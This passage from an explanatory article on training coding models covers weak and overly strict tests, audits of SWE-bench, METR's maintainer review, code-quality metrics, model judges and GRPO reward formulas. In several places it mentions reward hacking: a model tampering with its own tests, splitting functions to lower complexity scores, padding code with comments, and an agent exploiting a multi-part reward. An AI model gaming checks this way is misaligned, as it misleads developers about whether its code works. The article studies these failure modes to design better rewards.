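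The higher figure depends partly on how the patches were produced and judged. Both models could see part of the reference fix, and Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0% when it couldn't. Rajan also counted a patch as wrong if it behaved differently from the reference on any input tried, although some differences are harmless. When only the inputs described in the problem report counted, and part of the reference fix was still visible, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 21.8%.

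Models trying to solve the task write such patches much less often. Rajan examined 873 attempts that had been kept as fine-tuning data for an open coding model because they passed the tests. About 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case described in the report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these loaded only 400 of a library's 589 modules for reading programming languages. The rates in two other public training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these judgments.

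### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also be stricter than the task. If the prompt for `repeated_ids` doesn't specify an order, [7, 3] and [3, 7] are equally good answers, but a test written around one solution may accept only one of them.

OpenAI looked for such faults in 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

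- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that the task hadn't specified. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description hadn't mentioned. One developer's patch had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

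OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the tasks OpenAI didn't audit may include more.

Overly strict tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes. In training, such a test rewards a model that has seen the original fix but not one that solves the problem a different way.

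OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 27.4% broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and others too weak, and some prompts omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour.

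To repair the benchmark, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults, about half an hour for each original task, and produced a cleaned set of 642 tasks (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. But when Rajan attacked a sample of 100 repaired tasks, 23 still accepted a wrong patch, so a near-perfect score doesn't prove that every solution is right.

A language model asked to write the missing tests may get them wrong. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to catch known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Adding those 65 tests to a training set would have denied rewards to correct programs. The mistakes included a wrong import path and a check for the opposite of the documented behavior.

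Asking a second model to approve the tests didn't solve the problem. Its judgment that a test caught a wrong patch was correct in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. In one configuration, it classified seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. An earlier version of Rajan's paper relied on such judgments and claimed nine repairs out of 11, a figure that Gupta and Joshi repeat.

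The remedy is to run each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, and to keep it only if the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. With this rule and newer models, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set. The 61.9% figure comes from an older model and only 11 tasks, so it may overstate how often current models make such mistakes, but running each test twice takes little effort.

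Some faults appear only during training. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), the team audited its training environments before a reinforcement learning run and still made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during it. One public collection contained problems with empty descriptions, and another lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed. A model that can access its own tests may also learn to tamper with them, so the grader has to keep them out of the model's reach.

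### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A patch that passes sound tests may still not be good enough for a real project. The most direct evidence is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers weren't told which patches were human-written.

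The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR's unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Dividing 37% by 68% gives about 55%, which fits METR's conclusion that maintainers would reject roughly half of these patches even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

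That adjustment is uncertain because the 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap would still be large if the baseline were 61% or 75%, with maintainers rejecting about 39% or 51% of the passing AI patches, respectively, after adjustment.

The maintainers gave code quality as the main reason for many rejections, but they also rejected patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Better tests could in principle catch these last two faults, which are in the code's behaviour. Models also failed for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

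METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found that the tests were wrong for only one task. This result may differ from that of OpenAI's audit partly because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for its model. A test that rejects some correct solutions may also have correctly rejected the patch that METR looked at.

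The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving each one attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. It also helped the models, because the maintainers ignored missing tests in the patches, which a real project might not. The newest model was from September 2025, and the human fixes in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR study covered changes of more than 500 lines, but it had only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the work. METR doesn't claim that models are unable to write acceptable patches. It expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems, so prompting is probably worth trying before training.

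### What a program can measure

Code quality has several parts, and a program can measure something about each of them:

| Part of quality | What a program can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Running time and memory on chosen inputs | Whether those inputs resemble real use |
| Documentation | Whether a description is present | Whether it is true and helpful |
| Readability | Style violations, length and complexity | Whether the names and structure make sense |
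| Ease of change | Duplicated code and links between modules | Whether a likely change would be simple |

A linter is a program that looks for style violations and suspicious patterns without running the code. A common measure of complexity is one plus the number of points at which the code can branch. Here is a version of `repeated_ids` that passes every reasonable test of its output on short lists:

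```python
def repeated_ids(x):
    r = []
    for i in range(len(x)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(x)):
            if x[i] == x[j] and x[i] not in r:
                r.append(x[i])
    return r
```

It compares every ID with every later one. For 10 IDs that is 45 comparisons, but for 100,000 it is about 5 billion, which would take around four minutes at 20 million comparisons per second. The function has no description, and its variable names mean nothing. This version returns the same lists:

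```python
from collections import Counter

def repeated_ids(ids):
    """Return each repeated ID once, in order of first appearance."""
    counts = Counter(ids)
    return [item for item, n in counts.items() if n > 1]
```

The faster version goes through the IDs once to count them, then goes through the counts once. If loops, conditions and the word `and` each count as a branch, its complexity is 3, compared with 5 for the slow version.

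Efficiency is the easiest part to reward, because a developer can add a hidden test with 100,000 IDs and a time limit of a few seconds. Rewarding small differences in running time is riskier, because GRPO can turn a random fluctuation of a few milliseconds into a large advantage. Scoring speed in a few broad bands would avoid most of this problem.

The other measures are easier to satisfy without improving the code. A model can lower a function's complexity by splitting its branches among several small functions, which may make the code harder to follow. A check for missing descriptions would accept the false description "Return the IDs in alphabetical order". Training is unnecessary for spacing and line length, since an automatic formatter can correct them afterwards.

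### What a model reviewer adds

Unlike a linter, a model judge can detect a false description or a misleading name. But the available comparisons are mostly about whether code or tests are correct, so they are only indirect evidence of how well such a judge would assess readability.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers' labels overlapped with the agent reviewers' labels in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged. The humans named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. According to OpenAI, the agents found the same broad kinds of fault but undercounted them.

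Models also disagree with one another. Rajan had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review the same 169 suspicious patches, and Opus judged 60 to be wrong fixes while Sonnet judged 88. They agreed on 79% of the patches, with a kappa of only 0.58. In a small exploratory test, Zhang found that two leading models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs, and that even the best judge did much worse on these programs than on a weaker model's mistakes. This fits the earlier evidence that judges miss more of a stronger model's mistakes.

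Human judgment is also an uncertain standard. Maintainers in METR's study accepted 68% of the human patches but rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of their inconsistency seems to be over whether a nearly acceptable patch is good enough. This is a reason to use an anchored scale rather than a judge that answers only "accept" or "reject".

### Adding quality or multiplying by it

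Suppose a developer has a pass/fail test result and a judge's quality score from 0 to 1. Two simple rewards are

0.7 × tests + 0.3 × quality

and

tests × quality

The table shows both applied to a group of four programs, with the GRPO advantages in brackets. The second row is the slow, undocumented version of `repeated_ids`, which the judge scores 0.2 for quality.

| Program | Tests | Quality | Sum | Product |
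|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, well written | 1 | 1 | 1.00 (+1.27) | 1.00 (+1.70) |
| Passes, slow and undocumented | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 (+0.62) | 0.20 (−0.24) |
| Fails, well written | 0 | 1 | 0.30 (−0.62) | 0 (−0.73) |
| Fails, badly written | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 (−1.27) | 0 (−0.73) |

Adding the scores gives a reward of 0.3 to a well-written program that doesn't work. In this group, that program still gets a negative advantage because two others passed. But if every program in a group failed, training would favour the best-written one, just as OpenAI's formula for the security review could reinforce a wrong label. Multiplying the scores avoids this because every program that fails gets a reward of zero.

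On hard tasks, the sum encourages the model to improve only the appearance of its code. Raising the quality score from 0.2 to 1 adds 0.24 to the average reward whether or not the programs work. To gain as much from the tests, the model would have to raise its pass rate by 34 percentage points. Verma describes a similar problem, in which an agent trained to search for information learned to exploit a reward with several parts. Making the reward depend on a correct answer solved the problem.

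The product has a less obvious drawback. It gives the slow but correct program a negative advantage, because 0.2 is below the group's average of 0.3. On a task that the model rarely solves, that could discourage some of its few working solutions. A compromise, with the same form as the last formula for the security review, is

tests × (0.7 + 0.3 × quality)

This gives the slow program a reward of 0.76 and each failure a reward of 0. The slow program's advantage becomes +0.71, while the well-written program that passes gets +1.25.

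Any version that multiplies by the test result needs that result to be pass/fail. If the result were the share of tests passed, a well-written program that passed nine of ten tests would score 0.9 under the product, far more than the 0.2 for the slow program that passed all ten.

None of these formulas protects against a weak judge once most programs pass. When all four programs in a group pass, only their quality scores differ, and GRPO gives those differences full effect whatever their weight, as it does with a small format bonus. A model could then earn more reward by adding comments that restate each line, much as models trained on medical rubrics learned to write longer answers.

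Under every formula, a wrong program that passes weak tests can receive the full reward of 1 if it is neatly written. Security flaws and failures on unusual inputs don't affect the reward unless a test or the judge's instructions cover them.

Ease of change is especially hard to judge from a single reading, because it shows only when someone changes the code. A developer could test it more directly by having a second model add a feature to each program and then running tests for that feature. For `repeated_ids`, the feature might be reporting how often each ID occurs. Using this test as a reward would require another model call and another round of tests for every sampled program, and the result would depend partly on the second model's skill. It is probably more practical as an occasional check on saved checkpoints.
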